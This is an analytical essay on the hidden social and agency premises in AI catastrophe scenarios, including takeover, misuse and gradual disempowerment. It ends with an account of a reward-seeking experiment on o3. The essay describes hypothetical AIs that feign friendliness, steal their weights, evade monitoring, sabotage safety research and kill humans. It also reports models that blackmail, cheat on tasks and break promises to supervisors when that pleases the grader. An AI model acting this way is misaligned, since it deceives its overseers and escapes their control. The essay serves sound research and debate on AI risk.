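# Hidden Worldview Assumptions in AI Catastrophe Scenarios

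## The scenarios and their hidden premises

AI catastrophe scenarios are step-by-step accounts of how artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to human extinction, a lasting loss of human control or harm on a comparable scale. The novelist Samuel Butler wrote about machines dominating humanity as early as 1863, but the detailed accounts are much more recent, and most of them belong to one of three families. In takeover scenarios, AI systems seize control from humans, usually because they are misaligned, meaning they pursue aims their developers or users did not intend. In misuse scenarios, people deliberately use AI to cause large-scale harm. In gradual disempowerment scenarios, human influence over the economy, culture and the state shrinks slowly as AI replaces human participation, even if no AI rebels and no person intends harm.

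Writers often call these outcomes existential risks, but they define the term differently. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) counts any outcome that would bring extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) limits the term to extinction. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) adds a wider class of catastrophic risks, which starts at something like several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order. A world where people live comfortably on handouts from an economy they can no longer influence could therefore be an existential catastrophe under Kasirzadeh's definition but not under the extinction-only one.

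A premise is a claim that a scenario needs to reach its outcome. It is hidden when the scenario relies on it without stating or defending it. Writers rarely do this deliberately. They leave the premise unstated because a claim that everyone in their community shares seldom looks like a claim to them. Such premises also come in bundles, which Narayanan and Kapoor, who want society to treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, call worldviews in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They write that a worldview includes assumptions, vocabulary, interpretations of evidence, epistemic tools, predictions and possibly values, and that these parts reinforce one another.

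Narayanan and Kapoor have seen this difference in worldview derail conversations. Forecasters who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, ask them what the world will look like in 2027. They answer that it will look much like 2025. The forecasters then ask about 2035 or 2045, and treat the lack of a concrete scenario as a defect. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that dated scenarios are meaningful only within the forecasters' worldview, though an account without dated steps gives critics less to check. Kasirzadeh suggests that a similar gap separates research on existential risk from research on AI's social harms. Research on existential risk developed around models of a single agent acting on its environment, and its best-known figures often hold philosophical commitments, such as longtermism, that researchers on social harms find problematic or irrelevant.

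In the numbered chains below, italics mark claims about people, firms or governments. The rest are claims about machines.

### Rapid takeover

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the takeover scenario its classic form in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, breaks it into four phases:

1. Researchers build a "seed AI" that becomes increasingly good at improving itself.
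2. The system takes over most of its own improvement, and its abilities explode.
3. It draws up a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly and escapes human control if it has to.
4. It acts in the open, perhaps killing humans at the outset to remove opposition.

Two theses explain why a machine would do this. The orthogonality thesis is that a system's intelligence and its final goals are independent, so a highly intelligent system can have almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that systems with very different final goals have reason to pursue similar intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. In Bostrom's best-known illustration, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips might eliminate humans so that nobody can switch it off, then use their bodies as raw material.

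No phase mentions a government, a rival company or a public. The third phase works only if the overseers believe the pretence, and Bostrom ensures this by counting abilities such as hacking or social manipulation as "superpowers" only if they substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. Once an AI has such powers, what society does hardly matters, because society loses by definition. The scenario therefore makes its assumption about society earlier, when one system pulls that far ahead while everyone else, with AI of their own, stays behind. The computer scientist Ernest Davis challenged this earlier step on different grounds. Bostrom reasons that a small increase in brain size brought humans a spectacular gain in power, and Davis answered that the much larger increase before humans appeared had brought no such gain.

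Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, tell the story with more incident in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reviews both the argument and the tale of an AI named Sable. Together they run as follows:

1. Companies grow AI systems through training. Nobody can read, from the billions of numbers that result, what behaviour those numbers encode.
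2. Training a system to succeed also trains it to want things, and the wants come out strange.
3. *Sable's makers do no real safety testing, hundreds of corporate customers adopt it just as uncritically, and no meaningful regulation exists.*
4. Sable gets past its guardrails, steals its own weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and runs a copy that nobody monitors.
5. *Intelligence agencies detect its cyberattacks and blame human hackers.*
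6. Sable gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. *Nobody suspects an AI, although the plague lasts for years.*
7. It improves itself into a superintelligence, invents microscopic self-replicating factories and covers the Earth with power plants.

Kraus finds the italic steps unrealistic even for 2025, and even less plausible in a world with AI as capable as Sable. This objection weakens the story more than the general argument for takeover. Swoboda and colleagues summarize that argument in five steps: people cannot specify exactly what they want, AI systems acquire instrumental goals, their intelligence explodes, they resist correction, and by then they are too capable for anyone to stop. No company or state appears in any of these steps, so a defender can give up every detail of Sable's story and keep the thesis. The thesis still depends on a social premise, which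 is that people build the system and nobody with the power to stop them does so in time.

The most detailed takeover story is the work of Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, a forecast in narrative form about a fictional American company called OpenBrain and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Its "race" ending goes like this:

1. OpenBrain uses AI to automate AI research, and each model speeds up work on the next.
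2. *China centralises its AI research and steals one model's weights. The White House comes to believe that it must keep developing AI or lose catastrophically to China.*
3. By September 2027 a model called Agent-4 does AI research better than any human. Its training could not tell honesty from the appearance of honesty, and it has drives its makers did not intend.
4. Monitoring catches signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research. *A whistleblower leaks the memo, a massive public backlash follows, and Congress fires off subpoenas.*
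5. *A committee of company leaders and officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.*
6. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4.
7. *Officials give Agent-5 more and more authority. China offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause, most Americans favour talks, and the president carries on.*
8. The American and Chinese systems secretly agree on a joint successor, which kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

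Half of these steps contain a claim about society. This makes the story easier to criticise than Bostrom's four phases, but also more useful, because a reader can identify the meeting at which things go wrong.

### Christiano's two endings

Between sudden takeover and slow decline stands Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks that the powerful AI which takes its creators by surprise is probably not what failure will look like, and offers two other endings. The first is "going out with a whimper":

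1. Machine learning makes it far easier to pursue goals that people can measure quickly, such as winning a vote, than goals they cannot, such as helping a voter decide well.
2. *Companies, police forces and legislatures steer by measurable stand-ins for what people care about: profit, the number of complaints, the look of a law that addresses a problem.*
3. The stand-ins come apart from the real aims. Profit comes from manipulating consumers and capturing regulators, and reported safety comes from hiding failures.
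4. *People patch the measures for a while, until the system grows too complex for human reasoning.*
5. *Populist movements push for reform, badly directed. States that brake fall behind economically and militarily.*
6. Humans lose any real ability to influence where society is going.

In the second ending, "going out with a bang", some AI systems seek influence for themselves:

1. Training searches through a vast number of possible behaviours. Some belong to systems that seek influence, and these score well, because good performance is a good way to get influence.
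2. Such systems make themselves useful and look harmless. A test for niceness favours whichever system is best at seeming nice.
3. *People understand the danger in general terms but put off costly remedies until they get a clear warning.*
4. *Institutions come to depend on automation so heavily that they could not recover if much of it failed at once.*
5. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack sets off a cascade of failures. The influence-seeking systems stop cooperating, and humans cannot get rid of them afterwards.

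Christiano is unusually frank about the weak points in his argument. He writes that he does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. He also sees a difficulty in the third step of the second chain: a society that handles small failures well may grow complacent about the large one, because it never receives the medium-sized shock that would prompt it to act. Historians of industrial safety could test this claim about institutions.

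### Misuse by a small group

Swoboda and colleagues describe two ways in which AI could widen the threat from weapons of mass destruction. It could help design more dangerous agents, and it could put expert knowledge into many more hands. They cite an experiment in which researchers took an AI system built to find medicines and repurposed it to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. Chin draws the path from such a tool to a pandemic as a sequence, which with its social conditions written out looks like this:

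1. A developer releases a language model or a biological design tool that could help somebody make a pathogen.
2. *A person or group that wants mass death gets hold of it.*
3. *Missing knowledge was the main thing holding them back,* and the AI supplies it.
4. *They produce the agent and release it without being caught.*
5. *Health authorities fail to contain the outbreak,* and people die in very large numbers.

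The cyber scenario has the same structure. A malicious actor uses a capable model to attack power grids, supply chains or other critical systems, and the damage spreads, perhaps into a conflict between states. Chin notes that the harm depends on the target, that people do not typically regard cyber risks as catastrophic, and that the same models can strengthen defences. The scenario therefore needs a further social premise, that defenders use the new tools less effectively than attackers do.

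Both chains also end in less severe outcomes than the takeover scenarios do. Chin's biological pathway ends with mass injury and loss of life. Extending it to extinction or permanent collapse requires the further premise that the survivors cannot recover, and misuse scenarios seldom include an argument for that.

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) supplies the general theory behind this family. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. If the drawing continues, someone may eventually pull out a black ball, a technology that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely under present conditions. Those conditions are a limited capacity for preventive policing, a limited capacity for global governance, and a population with motives so varied that a few people would use the technology. Bostrom states all three of these social assumptions explicitly and believes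 people could change the conditions, though doing so would have drawbacks.

### Slow erosion

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, built the standard account of the third family and laid out its logic themselves, in six claims:

1. *Large societal systems such as economies and governments broadly produce what humans want, but nothing guarantees that they will.*
2. *Two things keep them in line: deliberate acts such as voting and consumer choice, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.*
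3. *If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.*
4. *The systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for humans.* AI may chase those rewards more effectively.
5. *The systems depend on one another, so trouble in one can make trouble in the others worse. Economic power, for instance, buys political influence.*
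6. *If several drift at once, humans probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the extreme unable to keep themselves alive.*

This scenario is almost entirely social theory. The machines only have to be cheaper and better than people at most work. They need no hidden aims or coordinated bid for power, because Kulveit and colleagues think that individuals and institutions following their local incentives could be enough to disempower people. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer afford land, energy or food. Much of the scenario's force comes from absolute disempowerment, but the everyday trends that make it seem plausible point mainly to relative disempowerment.

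Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis belongs to the same family but has a different last act:

1. AI causes many separate harms, none of them existential: manipulation, disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks, displaced workers.
2. *The harms interact and wear down democratic institutions, markets and trust.*
3. *Society becomes so fragile that a modest shock sets off failures which spread from one system to the next.*
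4. *Civilisation collapses and does not recover.*

She contrasts this with what she calls the decisive hypothesis, in which catastrophe arrives as one abrupt event. In her scenario the economy and the state break down, whereas in the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, both may run superbly but no longer serve people. Evidence that institutions are resilient would therefore count against her accumulative scenario but might not count against theirs. The second and third steps of her chain also contain the easily missed premise that damage builds up faster than courts, voters, engineers and regulators repair it.

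### Denying one step

We can test how much a conclusion depends on a given step by denying that step, keeping the others, and checking whether the conclusion still follows. Kokotajlo and colleagues in effect ran this negation test on their own story by writing a second ending that starts from roughly the same premises. In that ending, two members of the committee change sides, and the committee votes 6–4 to slow down.

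OpenBrain then locks the shared memory through which the copies of Agent-4 coordinated. It brings in several dozen outside researchers, questions isolated copies separately and catches them in contradictory lies. Agent-4 goes offline. Its replacement is weaker and still misaligned, but it reasons in English, so humans can follow its reasoning and discover its plotting. Agent-4 is the same in both endings up to the vote, yet extinction no longer follows by the route in the first ending. That route therefore depends on a premise about how ten people vote.

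The denial creates a different danger, power concentration, in which a small group uses AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. It begins when OpenBrain needs more computing power to protect its lead after the slowdown. The president uses emergency legislation to shut down the advanced AI projects of five rival companies and sell OpenBrain most of their hardware. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent, and a few executives and officials control it. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge in a note that the committee now holds the power over later generations that the machines hold in the race ending.

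The public backlash occurs in both endings. Removing it would change little in the race ending, where OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 either way. In the slowdown ending, the vote might well go the other way without it, because the text gives immense public pressure as one of the causes. The important premise is therefore whether public anger influences the people who decide.

The test has a limit, which Christiano identified in a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. He said his listeners could cut almost every single factor he was about to describe and still be left with some risk. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a scenario is a chain of six steps, each with an 80 percent chance given the ones before it. The whole chain has about a 26 percent chance, and denying any one step takes it to zero. If a second, independent chain of the same kind leads to the same outcome,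 the chance that at least one of them is completed is about 45 percent, and denying a step in the first chain only lowers the total to 26 percent. For arguments with several routes, the better measure is a premise's weight, meaning how far the conclusion moves when the premise varies across the range that informed people defend.

### Four groups of premises

The social steps in these chains and the claims about machines' goals fall into four groups: agency, competition, states and human passivity. In the original scenarios, some are much more explicit than others.

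Agency, the idea that AI systems act as unified agents with aims of their own, is the least hidden of the four because its proponents argue for it openly, though critics may find their arguments weak. Bostrom argues for orthogonality and instrumental convergence at length, and Yudkowsky and Soares devote much of their case to how training produces wants. Kokotajlo and colleagues add a note defending their habit of writing about hundreds of thousands of copies of Agent-4 as if they were one actor.

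The competition premise is that whoever holds back loses to whoever does not. Kulveit and colleagues write in their summary that those who resist the pressure to replace people "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". Christiano says much the same about states that slow down. The takeover authors are harder to classify, because their stories depend on a race that they do not consider inevitable. Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international treaty to halt the research. In July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group behind *AI 2027* proposed a verified slowdown between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence to 2040. The group still held that people cannot stave off superintelligence altogether. That position retains some technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adjusts to it.

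The scenarios contain much less explicit defence of their premises about states. Kulveit and colleagues describe AI as operating in a regulatory vacuum and, in the same paper, imagine a security apparatus able to predict unrest and prevent it. In *AI 2027* the American government wiretaps OpenBrain's employees and draws up plans to attack Chinese data centres, yet in the race ending it does not switch off one model for a few weeks. A government can be strong in one field and weak in another, or strong but unwilling to act. The scenarios seldom make clear whether a government lacks state capacity, meaning the ability to carry out its decisions, or the will to use it.

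Critics most readily attack the premise that people will be passive, often in a form that the scenarios' writers do not hold. Kraus charges that Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes assume a society that will "sleepwalk into superintelligence", and their story about Sable supports the charge. But they concede in their online supplement that public alarm may rise, though they discount it because humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks". Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that pressure in one system spills into the others and weakens the means of resistance. Christiano predicts populist reform movements. *AI 2027* includes a whistleblower, a furious Congress and foreign leaders demanding a pause. In these accounts people react and fail, but the writers usually assert the reason for the failure without arguing for it. Christiano, for example, says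 that the pushes for reform will not be well directed, but doesn't argue for this.

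## What reviews of the literature have found

Researchers have searched for unstated premises in journal articles, manifestos and podcast interviews. Their studies are good evidence about which premises each side of the debate leaves out, but much weaker evidence about which premises are false.

### What academic papers leave out

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who work at universities in Switzerland and Germany, reviewed the peer-reviewed literature in *AI going rogue?* On 27 September 2024 they searched two scholarly databases, Scopus and Web of Science, for work that combines AI with terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". The search returned 233 records. Removing duplicates left 188, and a check of the abstracts cut these to 110. Close reading eliminated another 29 that did not fit the criteria, which left 81 papers. At least two of the three reviewers read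 each one, with three questions in mind:

1. How do the papers define AI, link it to existential risk and understand risk?
2. How do they treat the timing, probability and plausibility of AI getting out of control?
3. Which material, institutional and economic conditions do they discuss, and which social circumstances?

The reviewers found that many papers define AI through a contest with humans, and that a considerable share bring in consciousness, sentience or autonomy. The papers often shift from discussing AI to discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches or surpasses humans across most domains, with little explanation of how one becomes the other. The reviewers also found calculated dates and probabilities throughout the literature. For example, Turchin put the chance of AGI within a few years at 5 percent and assumed that human-level AI would pose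 an existential risk as soon as it existed.

On the third question, Bareis and colleagues write that almost no paper "does justice" to the background conditions. They describe the literature's picture of AI, as an autonomous agent whose abilities simply grow, as technologically determinist. By their account, no paper starts from the struggle over chips, a financial bubble, right-wing populism or the concentration of AI infrastructure in a few hands.

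The reviews name exceptions. Thorstad argued that hardware growth and research productivity are declining, and that any path to better AI eventually meets resource limits. Leggett compared runaway AI to corporate capitalism, which already pursues the single goal of a return on capital. Singler studied how stories of an AI apocalypse change the way people see themselves today.

From these results they built a checklist for anyone reading a catastrophe scenario:

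| Subject | Questions to ask |
|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Does the author use games and benchmarks as proof of progress? Does the author equate human and machine abilities? Which metaphors describe the relationship between the two? |
| Loss of control | Does the definition of AI rely on speculative criteria such as consciousness? Does the subject change from AI to AGI, and by what criteria? What would prove that AGI has arrived and that humanity has lost control? Does the author treat superhuman ability as the inevitable result of more algorithmic power? |
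| Signs of development | Does the author expect linear, exponential or contingent growth? Does the author present the risk as something people can calculate? What tone, confidence and imagery does the author use? |
| Social and material setting | Do economic, material and political factors enter the argument? Does the author discuss ownership, infrastructure or regulation? Does the argument rest on theory and models alone? |
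| Who is speaking | Do the authors or their organisations have a personal, financial or political interest in drawing attention to AI? |

The fourth row is the most useful for finding hidden social premises. The second is also useful because authors often cannot say what would count as losing control, which leaves critics with nothing to check.

Bareis and colleagues limited their review to peer-reviewed work in two databases because they expected indexed papers to be better argued. They published their reading list as *Full list of literature corpus* (2025) so others can check what they included. The corpus misses much of the best-known work on both sides of the debate, which limits how far the findings apply. Bostrom set out the classic takeover scenario in a book, Christiano published his two endings as a forum post, and *AI 2027* is a website. The reviewers knew of an earlier survey that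 found that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate, and they concede that critical voices seem to publish outside the two databases.

The search also predates Kulveit and colleagues, *AI 2027* and the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, all of which appeared in 2025. The first two would do fairly well on the fourth row of the checklist, since Kulveit and colleagues write almost entirely about the economy, culture and the state, and *AI 2027* tracks who owns the computing power and what the White House decides. But a scenario can discuss society and still get it wrong, and Jedlička, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), argues that even the gradual scenarios neglect how technology is embedded in society. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviews a wider range of sources, including *AI 2027* and the *International AI Safety Report*, but it sorts scenarios by how concrete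 they are rather than by what they assume.

The main result has further problems. "Almost no paper" is not backed by a count, and the standard "does justice" excludes both papers that ignore the economy and papers that discuss it too briefly for the reviewers. Bareis and colleagues also treat the missing conditions mainly as things that slow AI development, and write that leaving them out frees it from real-world constraints. Some would slow it, such as a shortage of chips, but including social conditions in a scenario can also make the catastrophe more likely. A geopolitical struggle over chips could equally push governments to race, and in *AI 2027* fear of China is part of the reason Agent-4 is kept running.

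Their complaint about excessive calculation also needs some qualification. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a technical workshop on the subject, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that work on catastrophic AI risk usually leaves uncertainty implicit in a narrative and does too little explicit probability modelling. Both complaints can be right, because a single figure without a model behind it, such as Turchin's 5 percent, leaves its premises unstated just as a narrative does.

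### Human agency in the manifestos

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, chose a much smaller sample and compared opposing camps. They took one manifesto-style text from each:

- *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), represents people who warn of extinction.
- *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen, represents accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible.
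- The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critical scholars, who concentrate on present harms such as surveillance and the exploitation of workers.

The review compared the texts on four dimensions: the hoped-for or feared future each one describes, its view of the social order and its values, the role it gives science and technology, and how much control over AI's development it attributes to people, including whether it depicts that development as inevitable.

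Oldenburg and Papyshev found that the texts by MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR all present the future as more or less settled unless people adopt their authors' preferred remedy. MIRI expects superintelligence to destroy humanity unless governments coordinate globally and create an "off switch". Andreessen expects markets and technology to bring abundance unless regulators get in the way. DAIR expects AI to entrench existing inequality unless marginalised communities gain power over research. Oldenburg and Papyshev call all three texts deterministic and argue that such stories narrow the range of policies that governments consider.

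"Deterministic" is too strong a word for this, at least in MIRI's case, because MIRI warns that disaster will follow unless states act, and so must think that states can act. MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR disagree about whose actions count. MIRI looks to governments and complains that the laboratories are not taking the problem seriously. Andreessen looks to entrepreneurs and sees regulators as an impediment. DAIR looks to communities and rejects market demand as a guide to research. All three rely on a premise about who can steer technology, including Andreessen and DAIR, who do not predict extinction.

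Oldenburg and Papyshev analyze only one text per camp, which is a thin basis for conclusions about a camp. They partly acknowledge this when they call their analysis a snapshot. People also write manifestos to rally others, so they tend to express fewer doubts in them than they have. Christiano shares MIRI's concern about misaligned AI but openly admits his doubts. If his essay had represented the first camp, the result might have looked less deterministic.

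Oldenburg and Papyshev propose "pragmatic governance", in which officials regulate AI by its observed effects, run pilot programmes and revise the rules as evidence comes in. This also assumes that dangerous AI will first cause harms that are visible and small enough to recover from. Oldenburg and Papyshev raise this objection themselves and answer that most AI failures today can be observed and corrected. They point to nuclear regulators, who revised safety rules after accidents such as Three Mile Island, but leave open whether the comparison holds. Christiano's worry that there may be no medium-sized shock before a catastrophe is a reason to doubt that it does.

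### Where optimists and pessimists part

The largest of these studies, *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025), examines arguments made in conversation. It analyses 463 transcripts of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, whose guests include many prominent AI researchers and technology executives. In the 2025 version, the episodes run to April of that year and feature 408 speakers.

Language models did most of the coding. One model split the transcripts by topic. Two others then separately summarised each speaker's views and reconstructed the arguments, and the first combined their output. Each reconstructed argument has a conclusion, a set of premises and the links between them. A premise can be a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. The models also marked a premise as implicit if the argument needed it but the speaker never stated it.

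This produced 1,130 conclusions about AI's risks and impacts, of which 82 concerned existential risk. Of these, 43 were pessimistic, 26 optimistic and 13 neutral. Truong and colleagues paired every pessimistic conclusion with every optimistic one, which gave 1,118 pairs, and found real disagreement in 1,072. For each of those they looked for the root of the disagreement, meaning the earliest conflicting premise that did not depend on some prior conflict. They compared the results with what would happen if roots simply followed how common each type of premise was:

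| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from frequency |
|---|---:|---:|
| Causal claim | 37% | 28% |
| Forecast | 27% | 15% |
| Current fact | 19% | 38% |
| Definition | 17% | 4% |
| Value judgement | 1% | 15% |

Optimists and pessimists disagree mostly about causes and predictions, and rarely about values. Truong and colleagues found a recurring tension in the disputes about causes. Optimists tend to see AI as an artefact that people design and can therefore control, whereas pessimists see it as something that emerges from training and may behave in ways nobody foresaw.

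They also found that about 96 percent of the arguments contained at least one implicit premise, though many of these premises are harmless. In their reconstruction of an argument by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable, seven of the 31 premises are implicit. Five of those are value judgements, such as that the destruction of humanity would be bad.

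The implicit causal premises deserve more attention, because speakers left about half of their causal claims unstated, and causal claims were the most common source of disagreement. For example, the computer scientist Yann LeCun considers sudden-extinction scenarios implausible. His argument, as the models reconstructed it, depends on two unstated causal claims: that AI safety will develop much as safety did in other complex technologies, and that gradual progress leaves enough time for this. Both are partly claims about engineers, companies and regulators. Yampolskiy, by contrast, openly states a social premise, that incentives and easy access to computing power make a global pause infeasible.

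Across all AI topics, the share of premises left implicit was about 4.5 percentage points lower in pessimistic arguments than in neutral ones, while optimistic arguments did not differ significantly from neutral ones. So hidden premises are not unique to people who predict catastrophe, though reading only Bareis and colleagues might easily give that impression.

The percentages in the table are less reliable than they look. All 1,072 disagreements come from 69 conclusions, so one speaker's unusual argument can count dozens of times. The boundaries between types of disagreement are also unclear. LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about whether people can control advanced AI through design, and the models labelled this a dispute about current facts because each man asserted his answer without further justification, even though nobody can look the answer up. Academics and executives make up more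 than 60 percent of the speakers on AI risk, and few speakers come from government, so the podcast is a poor source on what officials assume about the capacity of their own institutions.

### Exposing a premise and refuting it

Truong and colleagues state that they do not judge whether any premise is sound. Bareis and colleagues go further, concluding that existential-risk futures are closer to "wishful worries", a phrase they borrow for problems it would be nice to have, than to plausible developments that policymakers must prioritise. They also think that talk of these futures distracts from present harms, a charge that Swoboda and colleagues examine separately. But Bareis and colleagues documented only that authors failed to defend their premises. An undefended premise may still be true, and they write earlier in the paper that nobody can prove or disprove these futures.

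The last row of their checklist could lead readers to a similar mistake, dismissing an argument because someone profits from it. AI companies may well gain from talk of immensely powerful machines, and Bareis and colleagues argue that it raises the companies' value. But smoke alarm makers also gain from fear of fire, and fire is still a real danger. An interest is a good reason to discount someone's unsupported word, such as an executive's probability of doom given without an argument. When there is an argument, readers can check its steps no matter who profits from it.

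The link between people's interests and their views on AI risk is also unclear. Bareis and colleagues list Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance among the factors that moved existential risk to the centre of American policymaking, but Oldenburg and Papyshev use Andreessen's manifesto to represent the camp that rejects warnings about that risk. Truong and colleagues found that technology executives on the podcast were, if anything, less likely than academics to reach pessimistic conclusions about AI, although the difference was only marginally significant.

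Exposing a premise still limits how confident anyone should be in a scenario, because a scenario that needs the premise cannot be more likely than the premise itself. A reader who gives the premise a 30 percent chance cannot give that route to catastrophe more than 30 percent, however strong the other steps are. Refuting the premise requires evidence that it is false or very improbable. Thorstad tries to provide such evidence from trends in hardware and research productivity, but his argument would be weaker if AI kept improving quickly despite those trends. Even a successful refutation might change only the predicted date of a catastrophe. If scarce chips delay a takeover by ten years, the case for an eventual takeover may be as strong as before.

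Some premises are easier to test than others. Truong and colleagues think that experiments, evaluations or simulations could directly address disputes about the effects of regulation and whether people could manage a catastrophe. They expect research to narrow the range of reasonable answers about whether humans can keep control of advanced AI, but not to settle the question. They are least hopeful about resolving whether the danger lies in human misuse or in the nature of advanced AI itself, because they see this as a disagreement between models of the world, which evidence can do little to resolve.

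## The premise that AI acts as an agent with its own aims

A takeover story in which an AI wants something, plans for it and betrays its makers relies on four separate claims:

1. AI systems have stable aims that persist from one situation to the next.
2. Those aims give the systems reason to gain power.
3. Many copies of a system act as one.
4. Greater intelligence brings power over people and institutions.

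Takeover scenarios depend on all four claims, but not equally. Bostrom's seed AI is so far ahead of everyone else that it hardly needs accomplices, whereas the plot of *AI 2027* fails if some copies of Agent-4 inform on the others. Christiano's "bang" requires less coordination among copies, since a shared shock might make many systems stop cooperating at once without any agreement among them. Misuse scenarios need none of the four claims, because the human attacker supplies the aim, and an AI with its own aims might refuse to help. Kulveit and colleagues present gradual disempowerment as needing none of them either, though it may implicitly depend on some misalignment.

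### Corporations, markets and groups of AI agents

It is often unclear whether something counts as an agent. A workable test is to block the way it reaches a result and see whether it finds another way to reach the same result.

A corporation can be described as an agent with its own aims. If a regulator bans a product, the company may redesign it or sell it abroad, and the pursuit of profit explains both responses. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, point out that nobody can easily switch Microsoft off as if it were a tool, yet Microsoft cannot easily take over the world. They place it in the middle of a continuum from powerless agents to unstoppable ones, and expect AI systems to spend time there too. But Microsoft consists of people, who can check its power by quitting, leaking documents or testifying in court. A corporation staffed by copies of an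 AI would lose that check if the copies acted as one.

A market is a harder case. When a government bans a drug, the price rises and smugglers find new routes, so the market as a whole seems to work around the ban. Yet no one in it is trying to preserve the market, since each smuggler just wants money. A market cannot plan or keep a secret, but governments still find it very hard to stop. Gradual disempowerment relies on this kind of process, so an argument that AI systems are not agents does not refute that scenario.

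Copies of an AI agent working as a group might share an aim, roughly as the staff of a well-run company do, or each might pursue its own score, with the group's behaviour as a by-product.

### Whether training produces stable aims

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives an AI preferences that are "practically impossible to predict" and very unlikely to match human ones. They compare training to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but gave them other desires, such as a love of ice cream. Barnett and colleagues, who founded Mechanize to automate work, reply that the comparison fails. Evolution can adjust only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, adjusts every parameter directly, so Barnett and colleagues expect a much closer match between what developers train for and what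 they get.

Barnett and colleagues also object to the evidence from Yudkowsky and Soares, who list cases of AI systems blackmailing people, cheating on coding tasks and flattering users. They argue that all of this is recognisably human behaviour and therefore no sign of alien drives. That is a fair point about the word "alien", but a takeover does not require alien aims, since people with ordinary human motives have staged many coups.

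Barnett and colleagues' main charge is that the theory is unfalsifiable. When an AI behaves well, Yudkowsky and Soares discount it because training selected for friendly behaviour, whatever the motive. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies plans to poison the office. Such a plot is logically possible, but nobody should believe in it without specific evidence.

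The best reply is that the coworker, unlike an AI, was not trained. If someone had graded his behaviour thousands of times and altered his brain whenever he failed to bring cookies, the cookies would be weak evidence of how he felt about his colleagues. An AI's good behaviour under grading is likewise consistent with it pursuing either what its developers want or high marks. These two aims would lead to different behaviour when high marks require something the developers don't want, so an experiment can distinguish them.

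*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI. The paper defines reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one example, a user asked a model for a random odd number while a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

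To measure the tendency, they trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that its grader rewards a certain coding style and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. The "grader gap" is how often the first copy uses the style minus how often the second does. As a hypothetical example, if the first copy used it in 70 percent of programs and the second in 30 percent, the gap would be 40 points in the grader's favour. A model unaffected by either preference would score about zero.

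The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and a grader scores the results. The gap tended to grow as training went on, while the model's preferences among other authorities, such as users and the law, changed much less. The pattern extended to honesty. In one test the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task, and whether the late version kept the promise depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. The measure also gave a sensible result for a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat, with the gap rising from 33 to 86 points.

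This is good evidence for one kind of stable aim, since the same tendency appeared in trivial matters of style and in questions of honesty. It also weakens the reassuring reply that developers get what they train for. They train for high scores, and in this case they seem to have got a model that increasingly aimed for high scores. The study does not settle whether the model seeks power, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it seeks approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal. They also did not examine whether copies cooperate or whether intelligence brings power.

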